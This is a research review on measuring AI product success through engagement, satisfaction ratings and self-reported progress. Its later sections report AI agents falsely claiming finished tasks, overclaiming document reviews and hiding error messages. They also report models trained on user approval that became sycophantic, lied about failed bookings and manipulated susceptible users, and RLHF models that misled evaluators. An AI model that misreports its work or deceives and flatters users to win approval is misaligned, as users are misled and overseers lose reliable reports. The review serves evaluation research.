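People who use chatbots a lot often report worse well-being, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

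Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. These results account for participants' starting scores, but the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect.

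In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those assigned text. Yet among people who spent similar amounts of time, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although these advantages faded among heavy users. So a design that raised engagement was not clearly worse for people. This comparison isn't purely experimental, because the voice itself changed how long people talked, and voice and text users with equal times may be different sorts of people. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

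In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing what engagement training might do. They altered a language model's internal activity to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, chatty and apparently invested in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold to very warm, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people formed a comparison group that had only one conversation.

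In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They did not find the warmer models more helpful at any stage, and the average difference was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. But they became more attached to the warmer models. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with these models and rose faster, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health compared with a single session.

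The topic of conversation had a similar effect. People assigned to discuss emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, but found it 4.3 points less helpful. A company that treated reliance as a sign of success would have ranked the emotional conversations above the political ones, the reverse of how users ranked them by helpfulness.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. This is also a reason to distrust week-long A/B tests like Meta's, since some of the appeal they measure may later wear off. However, Kirk and colleagues set the models' warmth themselves and did not train them for engagement. People liked moderately warm models best and reacted against very warm ones, so training for engagement might well stop before models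 became very warm.

Interpreting changes over time also requires a control group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used versions that had access to earlier conversations or to survey information about the user, and others used a version without personalisation. Several aspects of how people interacted with the AI changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Without a control group, a company that added memory to its chatbot and saw users grow closer to it could easily credit the memory for a change that came mainly from repeated use.

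These experiments don't show how optimising a chatbot for engagement affects users' well-being. The tests at Chai and Meta randomly assigned people to chatbots optimised for engagement but judged the chatbots mainly by engagement. Fang and Kirk measured well-being but didn't optimise anything for engagement. To measure that effect, a company would have to randomly assign people to a model trained for engagement or one trained another way, then check how they are doing some time later. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, recommends voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. It suggests using these follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only once researchers have validated them.

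### What return visits can show

The best argument for engagement as a measure is based on voluntary use over a long period. A click may be an impulse or a mistake, but someone who comes back every week for months has had many chances to reconsider. Return visits can also be measured for all users, whereas users in Chen and colleagues' study rated only about 5% of their sessions. Bing's preference for sessions per user and the inconsistent-preferences model both support this argument, because impulse affects the decision to start a visit less than the decision to continue one.

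For the AI tutor, this argument works only if students are free to leave. If a school makes the tutor compulsory, a return visit is no more informative than the locked "I understand this now" button. Reminders and notifications also weaken the signal, because they prompt visits that students might not otherwise have made.

Return visits can also be very slow to reflect a loss of benefit. In the example where rising moreishness cut a session's benefit from 4 to 0, a user with W = 1 kept visiting throughout. Running an experiment for longer doesn't always give a more precise estimate of the effect either, as Kohavi and colleagues found for several of Microsoft's key metrics.

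In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking models made people more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future, even though they enjoyed the conversations less. If people can want to return more without benefiting more, then their decision to visit isn't purely a considered one, and visit counts won't reliably distinguish a useful product from one that is merely hard to give up. This is probably a bigger worry for companion chatbots than for a mathematics tutor, but the tutor company could create the same problem by training its tutor to act like a friend.

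Finally, success can end the need to return. A student who has mastered fractions has no reason to come back for more lessons on them. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user instead of sessions, but they could not identify tasks. The tutor company can, because it knows which topic each session covers. It is a fairly good sign when a student voluntarily returns to start a new topic. If the student returns for the fourth time to a topic the tutor has already explained, the tutor has probably not been explaining it well.

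## Satisfaction ratings and task success

The tutor company could ask students how the lesson went instead of inferring success from return visits. Satisfaction is a person's stated approval of an interaction, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a thumbs-up. It should be better evidence of success than engagement, because the person has at least tried to judge the interaction. How much better depends on whether the person can tell if the task succeeded.

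### What a rater can see

Someone who talks to an AI agent can judge its tone, its clarity and whether it seemed to solve the problem, but often can't see whether it did. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a simulated customer who asked a shop's agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple v-neck. The agent checked his identity, listed the options and reported that both changes had gone through, but one pending order had not changed in the shop's database. Human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, which is understandable because nothing the customer could see looked wrong.

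A student who needs a lesson may not know enough to spot the tutor's mistakes, even when all the evidence is visible. One of the paper's tutoring examples is about how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The human rating was 10 out of 10.

### A blind panel and 150 conversations

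Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested a common way of choosing between versions of an agent. A company has a language model play the customers, has an LLM judge score the conversations, and releases the version with the higher score. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service in which success depends mainly on a program that checks the final state of the database.

Three people who didn't know the outcomes read 150 of these conversations and rated each for satisfaction from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed quite well. The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations (an average rating of 5 or more), and 23 of those had failed (57.5%). Of the other 110, 63 had failed (57.3%). Across the full range of ratings, the AUC was 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is consistent with chance (0.5). The panel's ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness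 to return were about as uninformative.

LLM judges used two prompts to score the same conversations. The "shopper" prompt told the judge to react as an ordinary customer and showed it only what a customer would see. The "supervisor" prompt told the judge to check whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task, and also showed it the customer's goal and the agent's database calls.

| Rater | Conversations rated satisfactory | Share of those that failed |
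|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 40 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as shopper | 84 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 as shopper | 126 | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as supervisor | 63 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 as supervisor | 57 | 50.9% |
| All 150 conversations | n/a | 57.3% |

The supervisor did much better on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations with 25 agent configurations from six providers. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of the full set, and its AUC was 0.73. Comparing this with the panel's AUC of 0.44 exaggerates the difference between them, because the two figures come from different conversations. On the panel's 150 conversations, nearly half of those the supervisor accepted had failed. The supervisor also had more evidence and different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

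Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about task success. That fits the panel's results but is probably too strong for the shopper judge, where satisfaction is weak evidence of success. On the larger set, 32.7% of the conversations that satisfied the shopper had failed, compared with 40.2% overall, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's reported AUC of 0.49. In a separate run on retail tasks, the figures were 52.9% and 68%.

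The panel's result may not hold for real customers, because the customers in these conversations were language models and the raters were bystanders with no order to lose. Raters were instructed to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem, so a weak link between their ratings and task success is less surprising. The conversations also appear to come from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers deliberately handicapped in some versions. Since they chose the sample to cover particular groups, 57.3% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

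LLM judges may not be good substitutes for real users either. The shopper's ratings were close to those of bystanders, correlating with the panel's at about 0.85. But in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 21 people used a tool that writes personalised research reports, and LLM judges then tried to predict how satisfied these users were. The judges never did better than always guessing the most common answer.

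### Choosing between agents

The supervisor judge's ranking of the 25 configurations nearly matched their ranking by success rate (rank correlation 0.94). When two configurations' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one in only 0.9% of pairs. But companies more often choose between two good versions, and in the 87 pairs with a smaller difference, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. The 95% interval for that figure is wide, from 12% to 50%.

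Some of those 31% may not be mistakes. Most of the success rates had standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the true order of a close pair is often unclear. Averaging four judges gave exactly the same error rate, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. When the judge declined to choose if the gap in scores was within the noise, the error rate fell to 15% among the close pairs it still ranked, but those were fewer than half of the close pairs.

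Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately impaired an agent to test which measures would reflect the damage. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 versions, four of them crippled by limits such as six steps per conversation or 72 tokens per output. Success fell from 66% in the best versions to 5% in the crippled ones, while the shopper's rating fell by only about half a point out of 7. The version limited to six steps completed no tasks, yet the human panel rated it 4.64, higher than all but one of the other versions. It was polite and helpful in every message until it ran out of steps. The panel rated the other three crippled versions between 2.7 and 3.1, below every working version, so people do notice some kinds of failure, perhaps because those agents' messages broke off halfway.

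A free check that records only whether the conversation reached its normal end caught these failures at least as well as the supervisor did. Across the 12 versions, it correlated with success at 0.87, against 0.80 for the supervisor. But only 3.5% of the failures among the 25 ordinary configurations were conversations that broke off early. The check would have missed the rest, which ended normally with the wrong result.

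Based on these results, Bodhwani and colleagues propose a routine they call "calibrate-then-trust". The company first runs the judge and the outcome check together on a representative benchmark to learn where the judge is reliable. It then uses the judge alone in those cases, and the free check on every small change. It repeats the full comparison when it changes the judge or the simulated customers, when the candidates include new kinds of agent, or when the candidates' results are too close to show which is better.

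They prefer this routine to correcting the judge's scores because their corrections failed. Adjusting for the type of customer raised the judge's correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the adjustment, but on a type of customer left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68. This doesn't rule out a different kind of correction, which uses a small audited sample to adjust an average. A weakness of the routine is that it assumes nobody tunes the agent to raise the judge's scores between audits. They warn against tuning on satisfaction but don't test its effects.

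### Single conversations and averages

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) seems to contradict the panel's result. The researchers had 776 people each talk for ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants. In 284 of the conversations, people had a task, such as booking a flight or managing a calendar, and software recorded how many of the required steps the assistant completed. Assistants that completed more steps tended to receive higher satisfaction ratings (correlation 0.87).

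That correlation is between the averages for seven assistants, not across the 284 individual conversations. Gan and colleagues don't report the correlation across conversations, but how low it could be can be estimated from their averages and standard errors. If satisfaction were unrelated to progress within each assistant's conversations, the correlation across all 284 would be only about 0.13, even with the seven averages correlating at 0.87. The ratings could then be a sound way to choose an assistant but not to train one, as with tutors A and B.

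The true figure is probably higher than 0.13, because people's own judgments of the assistant's effectiveness correlated with their satisfaction at 0.78. But averaging raises correlations a great deal in this study. Ratings of naturalness and effectiveness correlated at 0.53 across individual conversations and at 0.95 when averaged for each of the seven assistants.

The customer-service agents showed the same pattern. The shopper judge's ratings predicted success poorly in single conversations, but its average ratings for the 25 configurations correlated with success at about 0.77 and ranked 90% of the clearly different pairs correctly. Even the human panel's ratings, which had a slightly negative relation to success across single conversations, correlated with it at about 0.5 when averaged for each of the 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from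 whether ratings are averaged or compared one conversation at a time.

Satisfaction ratings track task success partly because stronger models tend to be better at several things at once, including completing tasks and sounding helpful. The agreement is therefore fragile when a model is good at only one of these. One setting of Qwen3-32B succeeded on 37% of the customer-service tasks and one setting of Llama-3.3-70B on 35%, but the shopper rated them 5.6 and 2.7 out of 7. Among the voice assistants, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 56% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 37%, yet people were slightly more satisfied with Qwen3-Omni. With only seven assistants, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.87 runs from about 0.34 to 0.98.

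The studies also differ in more than aggregation. People using the voice assistants saw an on-screen panel showing which steps were complete, and they earned an extra dollar for finishing the task. They therefore knew whether the assistant was succeeding and had a reason to care, while the three customer-service raters had neither the information nor the incentive. The tutor company could give students similar information by marking a short test and showing them their results before asking for a rating. The ratings would probably track learning better, but the company would need them less because it would already have the test results.

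### Failed tasks that look finished, and the reverse

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web agents, tested more directly how seeing the outcome affects ratings. It gave nine AI models 74 tasks on websites. A language model played users of different ages, incomes and skills, requested each task in the user's own words, and rated the result. In 800 runs, the agent failed a task that required an action, such as sending an email. The simulated user first judged the task done in 56% of these runs, but in only 27% after seeing what had actually changed on the site. Because the rater and the run were the same both times, this is better evidence than the comparison of shopper and supervisor that raters benefit from seeing the outcome.

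The remaining 27% are not necessarily mistakes. Some of these users had asked the agent to prepare a draft and stop so that they could review it. The agent did so, but the benchmark's checker recorded a failure because nothing had been sent. If G is whether the agent did what the user wanted, satisfaction was a more accurate measure of G than the checker's result in these cases. A company that treats a program's result as latent task success should make sure the program checks for what the user asked.

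Some successful runs also got low ratings. Of 646 runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task, 26% got 3 or less out of 5. When the request used the benchmark's original wording, without a user profile, the figure was 10%. Part of the gap may again come from the checker, because it scored runs against the original instruction and ignored whatever the user had added. Agents also sometimes misreported their results. Among failed action tasks where the user hadn't asked the agent to stop, satisfaction was higher when the agent misreported the result (3.5 against 3.1).

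### Ratings that depend on the advertising

Satisfaction also depends on what a person expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same company. People who thought they had the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.8 for people who thought theirs was weaker. The gap was smaller after they had used the models, but it remained.

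The stronger models helped people produce better work, whatever the page had said. But the quality of the work didn't predict how people's impressions of the model changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for perceived intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted both kinds of change, with coefficients of about 0.5.

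The zero correlation is uncertain because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.30, which was also how well the human scorers agreed with one another. Noise of that size would hide a moderate link. Someone who says a model exceeded expectations will also, unsurprisingly, report a better impression of it afterward. The result about the description is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the description at random.

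For the tutor company, this means ξ can change even if the tutor doesn't. If the company advertises the tutor as the best in the world and then retrains it, ratings might fall because students are disappointed rather than because the lessons got worse. The company would need to show old and new customers the same description before comparing their ratings.

### Training on approval

None of these studies trained or selected an agent on satisfaction ratings, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain why some ratings failed to separate success from failure. Where they failed, the ratings were weak measures even without optimisation. Other work shows what happens when a company or researcher optimises for satisfaction ratings.

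The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

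OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. This shows that user approval can hide a fault and even reward it. It is weaker evidence that ratings stopped tracking task success, because OpenAI published no comparison of ratings with verified outcomes before and after the update. Users may have liked flattery all along, in which case the ratings were already biased and training exploited the bias. The update also included several changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy.

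Experiments can isolate the cause of a gap between satisfaction and task success. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model helped people book travel through a system that sometimes failed. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave feedback before finding out. In another setting, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, which would barely change an average over all users.

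Optimisation made the ratings less reliable in these experiments. After the model learned to lie about failures, a high rating was weaker evidence of a successful booking. But the researchers designed settings in which a false answer would please the user, and simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. The experiments show that models learn to give false answers when those answers earn high ratings, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products.

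*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, also 2024) comes closest to a before-and-after test with human judges. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards answers that people prefer. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems, were correct. They approved more of the model's answers after the training, although the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

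Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers and also became worse at evaluating answers, so their approval carried less information about whether an answer was right. If people had only become more generous about everything, the rise in approval would have been bias rather than decoupling. The models were small by today's standards, and the judges were short of time. A newer model might be right more often, which would leave fewer wrong answers to accept, but it might also argue for its wrong answers more persuasively.

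More recent evidence comes from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic, used an AI system to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false theory about someone's partner. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with this potential for harm. The study compared conversations, not models before and after training, so it shows that the ratings are biased but not that optimising them makes them less informative. Still, a company that trained on those thumbs-up ratings would be rewarding potentially harmful conversations.

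Once the consequences showed, approval fell below the usual rate in conversations where the user seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or to have let Claude make a value judgement for them. It stayed high among users who had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it. Asking for a rating later may therefore help when people discover the problem, as a customer does when the wrong T-shirt arrives. It won't help when they remain unaware of the error, like the student who still thinks the answer is 165.

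## Self-reported progress by people and by AI agents

Self-reported progress is a claim of progress or completion by whoever is doing the work. For example, a student who doesn't notice the tutor's mistake may click "I understand this now" in good faith. AI agents make such claims too, usually in a message at the end of a task. These reports ought to be better evidence than customer ratings, because whoever does the work sees more of it, but people can be badly wrong about their own progress even when they have no reason to mislead anyone.

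### Developers who felt faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether software developers can tell if AI tools save them time. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

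The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The measured times were also self-reported. Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and these records contradicted their overall impression. Recording the time spent on a task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under different conditions.

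The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were quite good. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. A manager could have used the forecasts to plan a week's work, but not to decide whether to buy the AI tools. The discrepancy ξ depended on whether the developer had used AI, so it distorted the comparison between working with and without AI far more than the comparison between tasks.

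Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. Some said the work took less effort. Easier work may feel quicker, which could explain the error, but the trial didn't test that. Experts who didn't take part were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

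Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from 16 people who knew their code unusually well. Their study also used early-2025 tools, which are now out of date.

### The 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

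The main problem is selection. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The notes of time spent also became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

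METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also thinks that its estimates understate the gain, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers' expectations roughly match their real gains, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

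Gains in speed and value can differ a lot even if everyone answers accurately. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. If the website hardly matters to the research, the gain in value is close to zero.

METR has several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI.

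The survey respondents' answers were fairly consistent with one another, but that is weak evidence that they were right. They estimated their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The developers in the first trial believed they had made a similar gain at about the same date, but their timings showed a loss. The two groups did different work, so the survey respondents could still be right.

### Felt and actual learning

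Students make the same kind of mistake about their learning, which matters more to the tutor company. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. Students either listened to a polished lecture or worked through the same material in small groups before the instructor explained it. The researchers randomly assigned students to one format for one topic and swapped them for the next.

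Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but felt that they had learned about half a standard deviation less. Working through problems takes effort and exposes confusion, while a fluent lecture is easy to follow. Anyone who chose between the formats by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

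Good results during practice can also mislead. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher.

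The students then took an exam without any AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the students who had practised without AI, so their large gain in practice scores didn't carry over to the exam. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, and current tutors may teach better. But the tutor company should still test its students without the tutor, because neither their practice scores nor their sense of progress can safely replace that test.

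### False success by AI agents

False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the recorded state of the environment shows that it didn't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common this is in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Bodhwani and colleagues used. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 ended in a state that didn't match what the task required.

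Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, using lists of phrases. "Has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labeled ambiguous. A hand check of 200 failures agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs. Because most runs succeeded, false claims were a smaller share of all claims of success, about 11% in airline tasks and 12% in retail tasks if every successful run also ended with such a claim. On that assumption, an airline customer who heard a claim of success could raise their estimate of the chance that the task had succeeded from 78% to 89%.

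In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, such as whether a phone worked again, only 3% of failures were false successes. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, perhaps because a customer who says the phone is still broken gives the agent a chance to correct itself before it finishes. But Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 false successes in one domain, and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

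False success also varied widely between models, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where coding agents handle a simulated person's email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the analysis didn't need phrase lists. Advani excluded two agent designs that never recorded "fail" and runs in which the agent recorded nothing. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failures. The sample was filtered and the models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate for current agents.

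Advani's counts also show that those agents' reports were a poor measure of task success, with an AUC of about 0.62. The agents recorded "success" 2,014 times and were right 589 times. They recorded "fail" 454 times and were apparently right every time.

### Judges and simple detectors

LLM judges have had limited success at catching these claims. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on telling false successes from real ones in τ²-bench. The best AUC was 0.64, and it didn't improve when the judges had the full task specification. Bodhwani and colleagues' supervisor judge reached 0.73, but their sample also included agents that admitted failure, which are easier to spot.

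Agents tend to end false and real successes with the same confident message, so the message does little to distinguish them. The judges still seem to have relied on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to agents that admitted failure than to agents that claimed success, regardless of the actual outcome. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, the best AUC for telling false successes from honest failures was 0.54.

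Much simpler detectors did better. They were trained on labelled examples to detect false success from counts of words and word pairs in a run. They reached an AUC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in their training data, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they used counts of the agent's actions instead. The clearest warning sign on AppWorld was an agent that repeatedly looked up information and then declared success without having changed anything. If people reviewed the 10% of τ²-bench runs that the detector scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

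The comparison favored the detectors, which had learned from verified outcomes while the judges had not. The τ²-bench detector may also have partly relearned the phrase lists that defined its labels, though a version that ignored the closing message did almost as well. It transferred poorly between domains, reaching only about 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Bringing the simplest detector back to around 0.8 took 50 to 100 new examples of each kind.

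### Reports of work that agents didn't do

A review of documents leaves no end state to check, unlike a refund, which a database can confirm. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. They asked 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within the models' context windows, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to claim success.

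In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. A user who assumed that a review was complete unless the agent admitted otherwise would have been wrong at least 63% of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

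Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. The rates of false claims they measured are therefore probably higher than those for ordinary tasks.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Their detection results imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. In a separate set of cases where the user challenged a claim and the agent backed down, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

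Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested change was never delivered. Another created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

A newer judge with better instructions can catch most such claims. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra split each report into separate claims and check them against the records of the run, using a list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The model had the same records both times, so the difference came from the instructions.

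### When a grader rewards the report

Training can teach an agent to claim success falsely if the grader sees the agent's report but not its work. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a claim of success that it accepts and h points for an admission of failure. It catches false claims with probability d and gives them 0 points. An agent that has failed can expect 1 − d points for claiming success and h points for admitting failure, so training favours the false claim whenever d is less than 1 − h. For example, if the grader catches one false claim in ten and gives no points for admitting failure, a false claim earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0 for an admission.

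Such a grader also weakens the reward for finishing the task. If more work would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, it adds 0.3 to the expected score of an agent that admits its failures, but only 0.03 (from 0.95 to 0.98) to that of an agent that always claims success. If the extra work has any drawback, such as using up a limited number of steps, training may well favour a quick attempt followed by a confident report. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, as with the tutor trained on clicks.

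*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. In its model, people compare runs that they can only partly see, and training on their choices maximises how good a run looks to them (M) instead of how good it is (G). If what people see depends only on what happened, and the trained system is worse than the best possible one, it must have at least one of two faults. It may make people overestimate its runs more than the best system would, which raises the average of ξ where ξ is positive. Or it may lower G to make its work look good, as when an agent fills its output with needlessly detailed logs.

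Their simplest example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume the installation worked. Training on that user's choices teaches the agent to hide errors, which is easier than fixing them. The problem would disappear if users reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, because they would know how little the absence of error messages meant.

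### Incentive or plain error?

OpenAI, which has some direct knowledge of what it rewarded, says that its o3 model sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, and that models can learn to trick fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn high rewards. This is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence, but Williams and colleagues' travel-booking agents did learn to make false claims when trained on approval, so the mechanism works at least in small models and artificial settings.

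Agents sometimes make false claims even when they know the truth. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't open a file or finish a download mostly guessed or invented an answer and didn't report the failure. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived users more often when the prompt pressed them to report success, including cases where they had already identified the problem correctly. Because that pressure came from the prompt, the result doesn't show what the agents' training had rewarded.

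Smyth and colleagues' results are more informative because their prompts were neutral. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had seen nearly all of it. This suggests that the false claims were not mostly oversights, such as one forgotten file in a long list, because oversights would have been concentrated among the nearly complete reviews.

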